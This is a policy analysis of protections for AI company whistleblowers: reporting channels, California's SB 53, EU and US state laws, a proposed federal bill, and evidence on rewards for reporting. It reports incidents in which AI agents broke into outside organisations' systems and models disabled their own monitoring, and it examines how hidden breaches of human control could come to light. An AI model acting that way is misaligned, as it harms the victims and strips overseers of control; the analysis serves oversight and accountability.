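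People who train the most capable models have few other places to work. Wang estimated that the 1,386 signatories of a petition in the summer of 2026 made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading AI companies, which implies a total of only about 14,000 to 17,000 people. A researcher with a reputation for leaking could find that most employers in the field won't hire them. Nonprofit evaluators offer another career, and METR has since hired Greenblatt as an employee. But evaluators need the companies' permission to do their work, so they may hesitate to hire someone a company distrusts.

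In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says this was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. A company with valuable secrets does have to investigate leaks, though. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Five people familiar with the company told The Indian Express that staff had for years warned OpenAI's leaders about poor security. One complaint was that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects.

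The staff who asked for tighter security were in effect asking for more compartmentalisation, which would make verification harder. If OpenAI lets fewer people see each project, foreign spies will learn less, but so will the engineers who might have noticed a breach.

Loyalty to the company's mission can also keep people quiet. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding his return, although many of them had a financial interest in the outcome. People who think AI is dangerous may join an AI company hoping to make it safer, and may fear that less careful people would replace them if they left. While working at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Even after their dismissal, he and his colleagues addressed their letter to the company's own board members and committees, and wrote that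 they were "immensely proud" to have been part of the team.

Belief in the mission can also work against the employer. Wiblin argues that many staff want to do the right thing and that companies are afraid of losing them, which gives staff leverage when they protest internally. Employees who joined because they care about safety may also feel more betrayed by a broken safety promise than those who came for the salary.

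### Where would an employee report?

OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns covers AI safety, the law and company rules, and prohibits retaliation. However, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that its reporting channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. An employee could reasonably hesitate to show evidence to the company's lawyers first. The Information reports that OpenAI has since updated its policy, following similar steps by Anthropic.

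Other companies offered less in late 2025. *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, scored eight companies. Three scored ten for explicitly protecting people who report violations of the company's safety framework or public safety commitments, and the other five scored zero. All eight scored zero for training staff and managers to use the whistleblowing system. A zero may sometimes mean only that a company had not published its rules, but employees who have had no training may not know the rules either.

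Nobody has yet published good figures on how staff see reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders, has designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI describes an anonymous online questionnaire, with a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension, about what concerns staff might raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. To exclude impostors without collecting names, AIWI includes questions that only someone from such a company should be able to answer. Respondents will be volunteers, so people with a grievance may be over-represented, while the most frightened may not answer. AIWI plans to publish a report, which could show which obstacles matter to respondents but not how often staff report concerns.

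Case histories suggest that insiders usually raise concerns within the company first. AIWI looked at six publicly identified insiders and found that all had used internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed each time. One was Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after she raised concerns about its research on AI ethics. Six well-known cases can't show how often internal reports work, because employees who give up, or whose managers fix the problem, don't become well known.

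Some staff will talk if they can do so privately. Gladstone AI, which wrote a 2024 report commissioned by the US government, told TIME that it had become a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers at leading AI companies. It published excerpts without naming the speakers or their employers. This protected the speakers, but readers could not tell which company to investigate.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

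The AI incidents of 2026 offer a rough test of how much outsiders depend on insiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which AIWI founder Koch wrote with two other advocates for AI whistleblowers, lists several cases in which the public first heard about OpenAI's rogue agents from someone other than OpenAI. It cites reports by Reuters and The New York Times. The list leaves out incidents that companies disclosed themselves. In July, for example, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's announcement that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* also mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its models had twice disabled monitoring systems.

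| Incident | Who first made it public | Known role of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | The victim, 16 July | Two employees had reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | The company, 30 July | None known |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German-language wiki | Outside investigators, through Reuters, 4 September | None known |
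| OpenAI agents breach an Australian Medicare site | The New York Times, 23 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | OpenAI or The New York Times, 25 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI models disable monitoring systems | The company, by October | None known |

No insider is known to have been the first to disclose any of these six incidents. However, anonymous employees may have been sources for the press reports, and the table can't include incidents that remain secret. Late disclosure can also reflect late discovery rather than concealment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

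The table understates how useful insiders would be in detecting a hidden breach of human control. Five of the six incidents affected computers belonging to outside parties, who had logs and a reason to complain. If a developer lets an AI system approve changes that people were supposed to review, there may be no outside victim. The closest case in the table is the disabling of monitoring systems, which the public knows about because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

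According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers say OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar's earlier questions did not mention these warnings.

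If this account is right, things went wrong only after two employees had recognised the problem and told executives with the power to fix it. The executives decided that speed mattered more. OpenAI later gave the employees' view some support when it said in October that its new monitors, tested on a replay of the incident, raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. This was the company's own test on an attack it already understood, so the monitors might have done worse in July. Even so, a regulator who had received the employees' warning in the spring could have asked a precise question about monitoring before anyone was hacked.

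### General warnings and reports of a specific breach

Some AI company staff do speak out. By July, more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition for the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development (OECD, *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development*, 2026). By September there were more than 1,300 signatories (Fortune, 2026). That month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Eight people known for their concern about safety had left OpenAI by May 2024, some of them with public criticism.

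A verifier can learn from these warnings that many well-informed people are worried, but not which commitment a company has broken or where the evidence is. The warnings are also much safer to make than a report of a specific breach. A petition reveals no confidential information, a company can hardly dismiss a tenth of its staff for signing one, and each new signatory makes the others safer. The few people who know about a particular breach have no such protection, and they usually can't report it without revealing something confidential.

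It would therefore be a serious mistake to treat the share of staff who sign petitions as a reporting rate. If 40 insiders knew of a breach and each had an 8 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, at least one report within three years would be almost certain. At the rate of one in a thousand used earlier, the chance is about 11 per cent, and the petition gives no reason to prefer the 8 per cent rate.

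Some statements fall between a general warning and a report. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power). Transformer contrasts this with OpenAI's promise to give the team 20 per cent of its computing power. When senators asked, the company said it would continue to keep a promise to devote 20 per cent to safety-related research over several years. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI could spend the computing power on other safety work or in later years. Leike gave no figures, and only OpenAI's records could show whether it was keeping the promise.

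The most specific public complaint concerned the testing of GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model released in May 2024. Employees said that the company had rushed its safety tests to meet the launch date, despite a safety pledge it had made to the White House in July 2023. An OpenAI representative admitted that the company had "squeezed" the tests into a week. Outsiders could see the launch but not the testing, so the case resembles a hidden breach of a human-control commitment, though the pledge was not one. The complaint specified the product, the testing period and the promise, and within weeks Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, cited it in a letter to Altman. OpenAI had already told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The employees and the company largely agreed that the tests had taken a week, but disagreed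 about whether that was enough.

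## What do whistleblower laws for AI company staff protect?

OpenAI employees who complained about the rushed tests of GPT-4 Omni accused the company of breaking a pledge to the White House. The pledge was voluntary, so breaking it was probably legal, and many American whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. Each law forbids retaliation only for certain reports, called protected disclosures, which it defines by who makes the report, what it is about and who receives it. A report must meet all three conditions to be protected under that law.

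The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, alongside state laws and judge-made rules. Protection therefore depends mostly on where people work, and most companies that develop the leading American models are headquartered in California.

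### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry. An employer may not punish an employee for reporting a violation of law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee is protected even if mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation. But the reported conduct must be something that a statute, rule or regulation would prohibit.

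*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates the gap with an invented case. A routine test shows that users could get a new model to plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company misrepresents the test results in public and adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to bypass. A prosecutor might find a law that applies after a disaster, but an employee who reported the results to a government agency beforehand could not count on protection against dismissal.

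A broken promise about human control raises the same problem. If a company says on its website that a person approves every training run, and then lets an AI system approve them, no general law obliges it to keep its word. An employee who reports this might argue that the company has deceived customers or investors, as the former Google employee did in the complaint to the financial regulator. That argument will become stronger for some staff if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public as planned, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under a Supreme Court ruling, Sarbanes-Oxley also covers employees of those companies' contractors. But a broken promise is fraud only if it misled investors about something that mattered to them.

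### How California made some promises binding

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) closes part of this gap. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. Every large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

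This duty can make a voluntary promise legally binding. If the framework allows only people to approve training runs, letting an AI system approve them violates SB 53, and any employee in California can report the violation under section 1102.5. But staff can't rely on this duty if the company made the promise only outside the framework, such as in a blog post, a usage policy or a speech.

A company can also change its framework and has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. An engineer who reports a breach may therefore learn that the company dropped the rule a week earlier. The law would probably still protect the engineer, who had good reason to believe the published version was current, but the attorney general might have no violation to pursue.

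SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees can for the first time correct such statements with legal protection, but only by telling the authorities. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. If a company sincerely promised last year that people would approve every run and has since changed its mind, the promise was not a lie, but it would be false to claim today that people still approve every run.

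Under SB 53, covered employees may also report dangers that break no law. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger to the public must be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

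The company in Bullock and Arnold's example would probably fall outside this definition. Tens of millions of dollars is far below the threshold, and an attack that a person directs has human oversight. A deliberate breach of a human-control commitment also fits the definition poorly. When a company lets AI approve its training runs, the model has not evaded anyone's control, because the company gave it the decision. The engineer would have to show how the change could lead to a disaster, which is much harder than showing that a human signature is missing.

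Staff may not know whether SB 53 applies to their employer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Of these, it could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. More companies have probably passed the threshold since, but they seldom publish how much computing power they use.

### The dispute over SB 53's narrow coverage

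In the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) argued that amendments legislators made shortly before passing California's AI bill excluded most people who work for AI companies from its whistleblower protections. He also wrote that the amended law protected reports about only four types of critical safety incident, three of which require that harm has already occurred.

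The first criticism is fair for reports of danger, but all employees can still report violations of law. The second is based on a misreading of the final text. The four types of incident help define who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report, so a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt.

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI points out that critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes a loss of property. On a broad reading, everyone who works on information security is therefore responsible for addressing the risk of an incident and so is covered, while on a narrow reading only part of the safety team is. A court may eventually decide, but until then employees have to choose whether to speak without knowing if they are covered.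 Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that such qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive.

The bill's defenders saw it as a substantial advance. The office of its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, presented it in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, as carrying out the recommendations of an expert group that the governor had convened. LawAI sees one merit in the narrow category of covered employees. Their reports should be better informed, because the people who manage these risks are also the best placed to judge them.

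There were also political reasons to keep the bill narrow. The governor had vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly lists Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups among SB 53's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. LawAI wrote that an earlier draft was "clearly drafted to minimize controversy". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a critical first step that should produce evidence for later policy.

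When a company breaks a human-control promise, the narrow category does the most harm if no framework contains the promise, or if the company's revenue is too small for SB 53 to make its framework binding. The critics' objection has less force when a large developer breaks its published framework, because that breach is a protected subject for every employee to report.

### What a dismissed employee can win

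Employers rarely say that they are dismissing someone for reporting a problem. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite her case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and write that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

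California law makes retaliation easier for employees to prove. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order the employer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

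An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover damages, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. For a company that has just reached SB 53's revenue threshold, the penalty is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue, too little to deter retaliation. Damages could be much larger for a highly paid researcher. But SB 53's own section on covered employees mentions only legal fees and court orders, and Tech Policy Press criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. Someone who reports a violation should lose little from this omission, because section 1102.5 also applies, but it could matter a great deal to someone who reports a lawful danger and can rely only on SB 53.

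Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send them monthly updates on any investigation and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with a director it accuses. LawAI warns that a company might work out who made an anonymous report, especially if few people can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying. Employees may use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, which is a stricter test.

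An employee can report outside the company by calling the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI writes that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement, but the Labor Code requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of what covered employees have reported. Those totals could show how many people came forward, but not how many knew of a problem and stayed silent.

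### The employers' case for confidentiality

LawAI explains that companies worry broad whistleblower laws would expose their trade secrets, which are valuable because they are kept secret. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights or methods by hiring one of the rival's employees. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

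Employers also object to the cost of lawsuits. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, describes their argument that awarding legal fees to employees who win would encourage workers to sue instead of settling. California's legislature rejected this argument in 2020.

SB 53 addresses the concern about secrets by protecting reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. Staff outside the covered category have less protection, because section 1102.5 does not protect employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act partly makes up for this. It gives people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Act does not stop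 the employer from dismissing them, and the immunity does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

Secrecy agreements add to the uncertainty. SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. Section 1102.5 prohibits any "rule, regulation, or policy" that would stop other employees from doing so, but does not mention contracts. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce secrecy agreements against whistleblowers, although the threat of a lawsuit alone can keep someone quiet.

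The employers' confidentiality argument is strongest for model weights and training methods, which a competitor could use immediately. Demonstrating a breach of human control usually requires disclosing less. For example, a list of approvals with names and times, compared with the published framework, could show the attorney general what happened without revealing how the model works. Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to limit who receives a report, but a weaker reason to limit which employees may make one.

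### The wider protection in Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers far more people than Californian law. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed workers, shareholders and anyone working under the direction of a contractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report, and the organisation the whistleblower works for. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, which also set the penalties.

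The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches in certain areas of EU law, which since 2 August 2026 have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly violating it, which could help someone report human approval that is only nominal, even if the paperwork looks complete.

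People can report inside their organisation or go straight to a public authority. The directive also protects them if they go public, but only if the authority has not taken appropriate action, normally within three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. If the employer penalises someone who has reported, it must prove that it acted for another reason. The employer cannot use a contract to remove these rights.

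The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to such a provider can send an encrypted, anonymous report in any official EU language. Office staff can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent it.

However, the AI Act does not oblige companies to keep every public promise. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk of losing control of a model. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. An engineer could argue that letting AI approve training runs violates the duty to reduce these risks, but the broken promise would only be evidence of the violation. Starting in December 2027, the Act will also require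 human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

The protection may also not extend outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but section 1102.5 protects only reports about federal, state or local American law, not the AI Act. A European court would have little power over a dismissal in California.

### New York and Illinois rely on general laws

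New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework similar to California's. It has no whistleblower section, so staff depend on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. That law covers employees, former employees and individual independent contractors who report a violation of law or a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that this protection can apply when only one person is at risk, compared with more than 50 under SB 53.

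Employees in New York must usually try in good faith to tell their employer before going to a public authority. Telling the employer could warn a company that is concealing a breach. But the law makes exceptions, including when an employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence or hide the problem.

Illinois has a frontier AI law, SB 315, and a general whistleblower statute that applies to all employees in the state. Under the general statute, an employee may report an employer's activity that they believe in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The employee therefore doesn't have to identify a broken law or show that a billion dollars is at stake. If SB 315 makes a company's published framework binding, as SB 53 does, an employee could also report a breach of it as a violation of law.

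### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and two House members introduced a companion bill. The Act has not become law. It would cover current and former employees of AI companies and their independent contractors, in every state. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a manager with authority to deal with the problem.

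The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed bill, would protect staff who report security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that staff would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

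Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove the "failure to appropriately respond" wording. Otherwise, an employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and the company could point to almost any response in its defence. For instance, if an engineer reported that AI was approving training runs, the company might answer that it had added a second AI system to check the first. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, since the current text would not count a breach of SB 53's framework duty as a violation.

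An employee who won their case would get their job back and receive double the lost pay with interest, as well as compensation for other harm. Someone earning $400,000 a year who was out of work for a year after being dismissed would receive $800,000 in back pay, but might also have lost $2 million in unvested shares. Courts have not settled whether such losses count, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly. The bill contains no fines, and they propose adding fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

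Under the bill, no contract could waive an employee's rights, so secrecy agreements like those OpenAI once used would be unenforceable against protected reports. The bill would not protect disclosures to the media. Bullock and Arnold accept this limit as a way to protect trade secrets, while Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent.

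In late September 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip a full debate and vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce a new bill and take it through the committees again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the current bill's support in both parties may help a successor.

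Another federal proposal could weaken the protection that already exists. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a legislative package that would block state laws on how companies build AI models. The block would last three years and could be renewed. According to the office of one of its authors, the package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Section 1102.5 would probably survive as a general employment law. But it would no longer protect a Californian engineer who reported that a company had breached its own framework, unless the new federal rules also required companies to follow their frameworks.

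### Three reports under each law

Suppose three people each report a breach to a public authority. A safety engineer reports that AI systems are approving training runs that the company's published framework reserves for people. An evaluator at an outside testing firm reports the same thing. A sales engineer reports that a military customer has removed human approval from a weapon system under a classified contract. In the table, the company is a large frontier developer and each person works where the law in question applies.

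| Law | Safety engineer | Outside evaluator | Sales engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected: breaking the framework violates SB 53 | Protected against the testing firm, probably not against the developer | Doubtful: there may be no violation, and the facts are classified |
| EU | Protected with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act | The same, and the protection extends to the testing firm | Not protected: the AI Act excludes military systems |
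| New York, from January 2027 | Protected, usually after telling the employer | Doubtful; an individual contractor has a better claim | Doubtful |
| Illinois | Protected with a good-faith belief in a substantial danger | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Federal bill | Only if there is a substantial danger and a poor response | Not protected against the developer; an individual contractor would be | Only if the disclosure is lawful |

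The safety engineer is in the best position, but that position depends heavily on what the company wrote in its framework. If it called only for "appropriate oversight" of training runs, the engineer would find it much harder to identify a violation in California.

The evaluator knows the same facts and has less protection in the United States. Section 1102.5 also covers reports of violations by companies other than the employer, so a testing firm in California could not punish its employee for reporting the developer. But the developer could stop working with the firm, and the firm would have no claim under SB 53. The Labor Code extends the term "employer" to some businesses that use workers supplied by another company, so an evaluator who worked inside the developer for months might be able to argue that the developer was also their employer.

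Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that it matters how a law defines who is covered. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries. For the AI bill, Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would include most outside evaluators.

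The sales engineer is in the worst position. The company's usage policy is not a law, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows waivers that the engineer may not know about. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The bill before the U.S. Congress protects only a "lawful act", and giving classified facts to someone without clearance would usually be a crime under secrecy law.

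An older federal law offers the sales engineer a better route. It protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office can receive classified information. The engineer would still have to convince the office that removing human approval was such a violation or danger. The inspector general also belongs to the same department as the customer.

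## Would rewards, asylum and safe channels bring more reports?

Whistleblower laws are meant to leave a person who reports a breach no worse off than one who stays silent. Some governments also pay for reports. Recent designs for international AI agreements would also offer informants a private place to talk and asylum in another country. Almost all the evidence on paying for reports comes from financial fraud, where the whistleblower can usually count on an independent court.

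### What the American securities regulator pays for

When someone volunteers original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. Awards come from a fund financed by violators' payments, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower waited too long to report or took part in the fraud, and can increase it if they used the company's own reporting system first.

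The table combines the SEC's figures with those in Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*, National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Each fiscal year ends in September.

| Fiscal year | Tips | From the same two people | From everyone else | Awards | Sanctions ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
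| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 | About $600 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 | $255 million | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | Over $60 million | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Over $158 million | $1.1 billion |

Total sanctions vary widely from year to year because they include sums that violators owe in other proceedings. They fell from about $2.7 billion in 2025 to $860 million in 2026, according to National Law Review's adjusted figures.

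In late 2024 Mondaq suggested that tips had probably peaked, since the number from everyone except the two prolific senders had fallen slightly each year since 2022. In 2025 that number rose by more than a third, even though the SEC paid only a tenth as much in awards as it had two years earlier. The yearly total of awards therefore seems to have little immediate effect on how many people come forward. Potential informants may care more about the percentage they could receive, which the law fixes. AI may also explain some of the increase. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers attribute a surge of tips to it.

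These figures can't show how many insiders would have reported without a reward. They also don't show how many of the senders were insiders, because the SEC also pays outsiders for original analysis.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, offers a better comparison. They traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed about 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

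In health care, however, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The economists attribute much of this gap to the False Claims Act, which lets a person who knows that a company has cheated the federal government sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Health companies constantly bill government programmes, so their staff can often use the law, while most frauds against shareholders fall outside it. Health-care fraud also passes through billing records that many employees see, which could account for part of the gap.

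Even with rewards available, reporting often damaged whistleblowers' careers. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reportedly was dismissed, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities.

Studies of exposed frauds miss the ones nobody found, and every estimate based on exposed weapons programmes has the same weakness. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about one corporate fraud in three is normally discovered. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at the accounts they inherited. The economists compared the frauds that then emerged at these companies with those at others. The companies operated under a free press and independent courts, so a verifier facing a secretive state should probably expect to find a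 smaller share. The SEC's reward programme began only in 2011, though, and might have raised the share since.

Rewards can also deter wrongdoing. Jetson Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied whistleblower lawsuits over false bills to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He compared spending on the disputed treatments with spending on similar treatments not involved in any lawsuit, and estimated that settlements worth $1.9 billion prevented about $18.9 billion in later spending. But he chose large, successful cases, and an average lawsuit would prevent much less.

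### Does money attract liars or displace conscience?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales looked for signs that rewards encouraged baseless lawsuits and found no larger share of them in health care than in other industries. But many claims under the False Claims Act are weak. The Justice Department investigates each one in secret and joins fewer than a quarter, and most of the others recover little or nothing. A claim can fail because the evidence is thin or the law is unclear, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often whistleblowers lie.

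The SEC's denials are also easy to misread, because a denial doesn't mean the tip was false. In fiscal 2025 the SEC refused awards to 275 people and granted them to 48, but it refuses even people whose information was true if its staff never used it, or if they came forward only after the SEC had asked them about the matter. It barred only five people for repeatedly making frivolous claims. The heaviest burden came from the two people who sent about 12,000 tips, and the rule that an award requires a successful case evidently didn't discourage them.

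Rotblat feared that payment would encourage false reports. It could also weaken the moral motive for reporting, because people who would have acted on principle dislike being seen as mercenaries. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). Participants played managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could break the law to benefit the company at the public's expense, and an employee could report it. The researchers varied whether reporting brought a reward, whether the public could express approval or disapproval, and how much the public knew about the harm.

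Rewards clearly increased reporting and did little to weaken the effect of public approval. The prospect of public judgement encouraged employees to report when the public understood the harm, but discouraged them when the public knew less about it. It may therefore discourage an engineer from revealing a missing approval step, since few people would understand what the software did and many might regard him as a traitor. Keeping his name from the public could matter as much to him as keeping it from his employer.

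Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel reached a less favourable conclusion about money in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), which used survey experiments with about 2,000 people. Rewards helped when respondents did not find the misconduct especially offensive, but were often unnecessary and could be counterproductive when they did. Both studies measured choices with little at stake, so neither shows how a reward would affect someone who risks prison. Together they suggest that money would play a modest role in getting people to report human-control breaches, and that it is more likely to move someone who sees a broken rule than someone already horrified by an illegal attack.

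### Talking to a verifier under surveillance

Suppose the engineer who knows about the drone update wants to tell a treaty inspectorate. Encryption would protect his message as it crosses the internet, but not from a camera above his desk or software that records what he types. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that he speak to the inspectorate in person, in a building it has secured, perhaps an office near his workplace.

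If an insider went to the building alone and by choice, his government would know whom to suspect. The treaty would therefore oblige the government to send relevant staff there at regular intervals. Scher and Thiergart similarly want reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. They estimate that countries could set up both in under a year. That is plausible for the practical arrangements, which need no new technology, but negotiating them could take much longer.

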